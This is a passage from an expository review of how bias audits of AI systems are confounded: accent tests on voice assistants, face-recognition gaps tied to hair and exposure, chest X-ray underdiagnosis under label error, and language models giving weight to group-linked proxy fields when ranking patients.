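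In several of the sets, all the speakers read from the same texts, so different words cannot explain those gaps, though the recordings may still differ in quality. Choosing the worst accent after seeing the results also exaggerates the gap somewhat, especially in a collection with 22 accents, because some accents will have high error rates partly by chance.

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, used synthetic voices to avoid problems with both words and recordings. They wrote 120 sentences and had a speech synthesiser say each one in 24 voices and ten styles, such as cheerful or whispered. There was one voice for each combination of two sexes, three age bands and four accents (American, Indian, Spanish and Mandarin). Every voice said the same sentences in the same styles, so the audit had no differences in words or style to adjust for.

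They played the clips to two voice assistants released in 2026, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live, and asked a question about each sentence. The share of correct answers was 5.7 percentage points higher for the highest-scoring accent than for the lowest with gpt-realtime-2, and 4.8 points higher with gemini-3.1-flash-live. These figures measure understanding, not transcription, so they are not directly comparable with word error rates.

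The design replaces assumptions about speakers with assumptions about the synthesiser. An artificial Indian accent may leave out whatever makes real ones difficult, or may add distortions that no real speaker produces. Google also makes both the synthesiser and one of the assistants. Shamsaie and Modarressi checked the clips by transcribing them automatically and remade the 3.1% in which more than 5% of the words were transcribed wrongly. This removed faulty clips, but it could also have removed faithful accented clips that were hard to recognise, which would make the gaps too small. This is again the problem of selecting a test set by its errors, even though the experiment was designed to avoid confounding. The audit measures the effect of accent on these assistants only if the synthesiser is equally good at all four accents.

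### Hair, brightness and synthetic faces

Face-recognition systems fail to match two photographs of the same person more often for women than for men. In 2021 Vítor Albiero, Kai Zhang, Michael King and Kevin Bowyer traced much of this gap to hair, which more often covers part of a woman's face. When they chose photographs in which men and women had the same amount of visible face, the gap largely went away. When they also balanced the photographs for make-up, women had the lower rate of missed matches.

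The systems also confuse two different women more often than two different men, and hairstyles did not account for this gap, so an adjustment that explains the gap in one kind of error may not explain the gap in the other. Albiero and colleagues found evidence that women's faces resemble each other more, at least as the systems represent them.

In later work with Haiyu Wu and others, the same group found that faces in photographs of African American people were much darker than in photographs of white people, even under controlled lighting. Photographs of two different people were more likely to produce a false match if both faces were underexposed or both were overexposed. The group recommended setting the lighting for each person. Because exposure is then a mediator between skin tone and errors, the finding does not rule out a fault in the systems.

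The camera can change the size of the gap. Cynthia Cook, John Howard and colleagues reported a test in 2019 in which 363 volunteers used eleven commercial face-capture systems. When the software compared photographs of the same person, people with darker skin had lower similarity scores, but the effect was much weaker for the better systems. The amount of light people's skin reflected predicted the scores better than their race did.

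All these studies compared photographs that already differed in many ways. In 2020, Guha Balakrishnan and colleagues instead generated artificial faces and changed one attribute at a time, such as skin tone or hair length, to test software that classifies people as male or female. An ordinary comparison of photographs suggested the software was biased by sex and skin colour. The experiment showed effects of sex, hair length, age and facial hair, but not of skin colour.

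This experiment directly tests an assumption that an adjusted comparison relies on without testing. It does not show that skin tone is harmless in general. In a 2023 experiment, Hao Liang, Pietro Perona and Balakrishnan tested face *recognition* systems on about 10,000 artificial faces, and the systems were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces. Both experiments relied on human observers to confirm what the image generator had changed, because using it to darken skin can also alter other features.

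Official tests mostly report unadjusted gaps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found in 2019 that false match rates in face recognition often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while missed match rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. In December 2025 the British government published a National Physical Laboratory test of the software police use to search a national database. At one setting, the software wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

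Hairstyle and exposure seem unlikely to account for a ratio of more than 100, but without adjusted figures nobody can say how much they contribute. Adjustment clearly matters for the smaller gap in missed matches. Whether it excuses the system depends on whether one treats women's hairstyles as separate from being a woman, which Barocas and colleagues thought unreasonable.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

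In medicine, the dispute has centred on whether the test data can support any conclusion about the model. In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* paper, Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on about 700,000 chest X-rays from three public collections. They counted an underdiagnosis when a model reported no finding for a patient whose label recorded a disease. Underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. Only one of the three collections recorded race and insurance.

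Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker replied in the same journal in 2022 that differences between the groups' data could have produced these gaps. The groups differed in age and in how common each disease was. The labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, and it may have made more mistakes for some groups than others. The original researchers had also split each collection at random into training and test sets, so any such bias would be in both.

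Label errors can have a large effect. Suppose a model reports no finding for 20% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, in both of two groups. Among the patients labelled sick, 2% of those in group A and 12% of those in group B are actually healthy. The measured rates of underdiagnosis are then

A: 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 90% = 21.4%

B: 0.88 × 20% + 0.12 × 90% = 28.4%

This is a gap of 7 points, although the model treats the groups identically.

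If the groups differ only in how common disease is, which Pfohl and colleagues call a label shift, a model that ignores group will have equal miss rates across them. A gap must therefore come from mistakes in the labels or from a difference in what the sick patients' X-rays show, perhaps because one group is older or has different diseases.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defended their findings in a published reply. In 2023 Glocker, Jones, Bernhardt and Stefan Winzeck tested part of the criticism on two large collections. They resampled the test sets so that racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, then recalculated the models' true and false positive rates. The differences became smaller but did not disappear. The results partly supported both sides, although resampling cannot correct wrong labels.

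Another way to account for difficult cases is to have doctors read the same images. In 2025 Yuzhe Yang and colleagues compared board-certified radiologists with newer models that learn from X-rays paired with text. The models underdiagnosed women and Black patients more than the radiologists did, and Black women most of all. Both were tested on the same patients, so differences in age and disease alone would not explain why the models did worse. But if the labels are less accurate for some groups, neither this comparison nor resampling measures the gap reliably.

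### Language models

Liu's audit of Qwen2-Audio also included questions about recordings, and another language model marked the answers out of 10. The average mark was 6.02 for men's recordings and 6.21 for women's, a ratio of 0.97. After Liu adjusted for the content of the question, the ratio was 1.00. Neither result was statistically significant. The recordings had no speaker labels, so this time Liu could not account for several recordings coming from the same person.

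In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) audited four language models by giving them pairs of imaginary patients and asking which patient should have priority. Each patient belonged to one of two groups, but the models weren't shown which. Some of the numbers describing each patient were clinical measurements that always helped predict risk. Others, which Wu and Xiao call proxies, tended to be higher in one group.

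Wu and Xiao held a patient's clinical measurements fixed and changed the proxies to what they would have been if the patient had belonged to the other group. They then measured how much this changed the model's chance of choosing that patient. The result is an adjusted gap in decisions, not in errors, and there is no raw gap to compare it with. Instead, they compared it with the effect the same change in proxies would have on a simple regression fitted to the same 80 example patients.

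When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression gave them no weight on average. The language models did:

| Model | Change in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 points |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 points |

Wu and Xiao then made the proxies steadily more predictive of risk. The regression's response rose from zero to 23 points, but the language models' responses hardly changed. DeepSeek's was 24 points when the proxies were worthless and 21 points when a response of 23 was warranted. An auditor who looked only at the size of the effect would see little difference between the two cases, even though DeepSeek was relying on irrelevant information in the first and giving useful information about the right weight in the second.

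The models seem to have treated a larger number as a sign of greater need. When Wu and Xiao replaced the proxies with labels from "level 1" to "level 4", the models' choices shifted by 7 to 27 points. With arbitrary two-letter codes that carried the same information, they shifted by −1.5 to 10 points. The difference was clear in three of the models and uncertain in DeepSeek. The models' accuracy in ranking patients did not consistently reveal these shifts, so an audit of error rates alone could have missed them.

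Without examples to learn from, all four models gave the proxies less weight when the prompt described them as facts about neighbourhood and occupation instead of medical measurements. For Sonnet, the proxies' effect fell by 21 points, to about zero. With 80 examples, it rose back to 19 points, even though the proxies still predicted nothing.

Wu and Xiao also used real records of patients with diabetes, asking Sonnet whom a hospital should call first after discharge. They changed the patient's insurer and source of admission to values drawn from another racial group with similar clinical measurements. The average effect was 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the regression. This is reassuring, but Sonnet did take insurance into account. When they made Medicaid predict risk and changed every patient's insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid, Sonnet's choices moved by 40 points, although the true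 rule justified a change of only 10.

In the imaginary population, Wu and Xiao knew how much each field should count because they had set this themselves. For the real patients, they had to estimate it from records of who returned to hospital within 30 days, and their rule predicted those returns only a little better than chance. Judging a model's use of insurance in a real hospital therefore requires assuming that such records are a good measure of who needed the call.
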